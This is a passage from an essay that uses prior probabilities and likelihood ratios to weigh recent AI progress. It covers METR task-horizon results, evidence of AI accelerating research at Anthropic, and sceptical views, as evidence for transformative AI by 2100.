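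Doublings may also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, studied 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes the early part of the trend less impressive, but not the recent part, since the relation between task length and difficulty is close to steady for longer tasks.

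AI systems remain weaker on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers have improved models' coding and mathematics with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. This method is much harder to apply when success is vaguely defined or takes years to confirm.

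The evidence closest to Karnofsky's PASTA concerns AI research itself. METR spent eleven weeks examining whether AI was speeding up work at Anthropic. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributes 80% of the present acceleration to help from AI. The estimate of twice as fast ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the tests, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR states in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

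Some forecasters changed their minds because of that assessment. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, infer that progress at Anthropic is 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this happening by November was below 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model. They now think that, unless developers deliberately slow down, AI will probably become good enough in 2027 for a company to prefer it to a team of the world's best human researchers. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

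They use several methods, most of which give a date between early 2027 and the middle of 2028. The agreement adds only limited support, because the methods mostly extend recent trends and several use the same METR estimate. The team's earlier scenario of very rapid progress, *AI 2027*, also overestimated the pace in 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measured progress that year was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and later raised the figure to about 75%.

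### How much more probable is this if transformative AI is coming?

None of these forecasters gives a likelihood ratio for transformative AI by 2100, so we have to estimate one. The ratio is easy to overestimate because transformative AI could arrive as late as 2090, in which case the AI of 2026 could be quite modest.

If we count calendar years from the end of 2026 and treat AGI as a stand-in for transformative AI, Davidson's central rule gives a 5% chance that it arrives within 20 years, 12% that it arrives later this century, and 83% that it arrives after 2100 or, in effect, never. Suppose the chance of AI completing week-long software tasks by now was 50% in the first case, 10% in the second and 5% in the third.

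| Arrival | Prior | Chance of week-long tasks by 2026 | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2046 | 5% | 50% | 33% |
| 2047–2100 | 12% | 10% | 15% |
| After 2100 or never | 83% | 5% | 53% |

The chance of transformative AI by 2100 rises from 17% to 47%, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 4.5. Almost all of the increase falls in the next 20 years. The ratio is very sensitive to the 5% in the last row. A reader who thinks AI had a 10% chance of getting this far even if it was about to stall would get a ratio of 2.2 and a 31% chance by 2100.

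Taken alone, the open problems in mathematics that AI solved in 2026 would look at least as impressive as its success at software. But computers can check answers in both fields, so the proofs add less evidence once we have counted the success at software. Suppose that, given that success, the proofs had a 60% chance of appearing if transformative AI is coming this century and a 40% chance otherwise. They would then multiply the odds of transformative AI this century by only 1.5.

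The acceleration at Anthropic bears more directly on the question, because AI that speeds up AI research is the first part of the process Karnofsky described, but it is also the least certain of the three. Some speed-up would be unsurprising even if AI never learned to choose research directions, because good programming tools help any laboratory. A further ratio of 2 seems fair, given that the evidence comes from a single company, is mostly redacted and includes a wide range of estimates.

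Multiplying 4.5, 1.5 and 2 gives a combined ratio of 13.5. If there is a 10% chance that the same mistake affects all three signs, such as giving too much weight to work that computers can check, the combined ratio falls to 6.

| Prior | After a ratio of 13.5 | After a ratio of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 88% | 76% |
| 17% | 73% | 55% |
| 5% | 42% | 24% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.3% | 0.6% |

On these figures, the prior still matters a lot, since raising it from 5% to 35%, the range the general reasons allow, at least doubles the final probability. Disagreement about the evidence matters about as much. Starting from a prior of 17%, a likelihood ratio of 3 gives 38%, while a ratio of 30 gives 86%. Ignoring the overlap between the three signs would be a worse mistake than getting either the prior or the ratio wrong. Someone who gave each sign a ratio of 4.5 and multiplied them would go from 17% to 95%.

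In the spring of 2026, a panel of experts and superforecasters gave AGI an 80% chance by 2100. Their forecast shouldn't go into the calculation as a fourth sign, because they had been watching the same progress, but it is useful as a check. Reaching 80% from a prior of 17% takes a ratio of about 20, which suggests that a ratio of 13.5 is not wildly high.

### What the sceptics dispute

Narayanan and Kapoor set out the best-known sceptical view in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to change the economy over decades because people and organisations are slow to adopt inventions and rearrange their work around them. This argument is about causes and doesn't depend on a low prior. They had already rejected taking probabilities from past cases.

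Kapoor read the latest results in the same way. Newsroom America reports that in November 2026 he welcomed METR's more open-ended tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them. Someone with this view expects AI to do well wherever computers can check the answers, whether or not it ever transforms the economy. If that makes the likelihood ratio for each of the three signs only 1.2, a prior of 17% rises to 26%, so this sceptic could start from the same prior as Lifland and still reach a very different conclusion.

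Their disagreement is also partly about dates. A technology that spreads over several decades could still transform the economy by 2100, so the essay is a much stronger challenge to a 2027 forecast than to Karnofsky's estimate for the century, unless slow adoption also keeps AI's effects well below those of the industrial revolution.

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* questions how people use METR's chart. Many who share it imply that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers, but it measures software tasks. Such criticism is also an argument about likelihood ratios. If the chart is worthless as evidence, its ratio is 1 and the starting probability doesn't change.

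Other sceptics do rely on a low prior. Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)*, a post on the philosopher David Thorstad's blog, describes a two-part case against several longtermist claims: they are implausible to begin with, and nobody has offered enough evidence to change that. It says that longtermists often answer neither part and instead insist that the claim deserves some nontrivial probability. This is a fair criticism of people who do so, but Karnofsky and Davidson answer the first part. For transformative AI, a sceptic of this kind still needs a reason to start well below 5%, and neither the number of centuries nor the years of failure provides one.

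The two kinds of sceptic should react differently to new results. If AI systems began to design tests that METR's staff considered useful, Kapoor's reading of the evidence would lose much of its support. But a sceptic who started at 1 in 1,000 and accepted a ratio of 13.5 for the evidence so far would need those results to be about 150 times as probable with transformative AI as without it to agree with Karnofsky.
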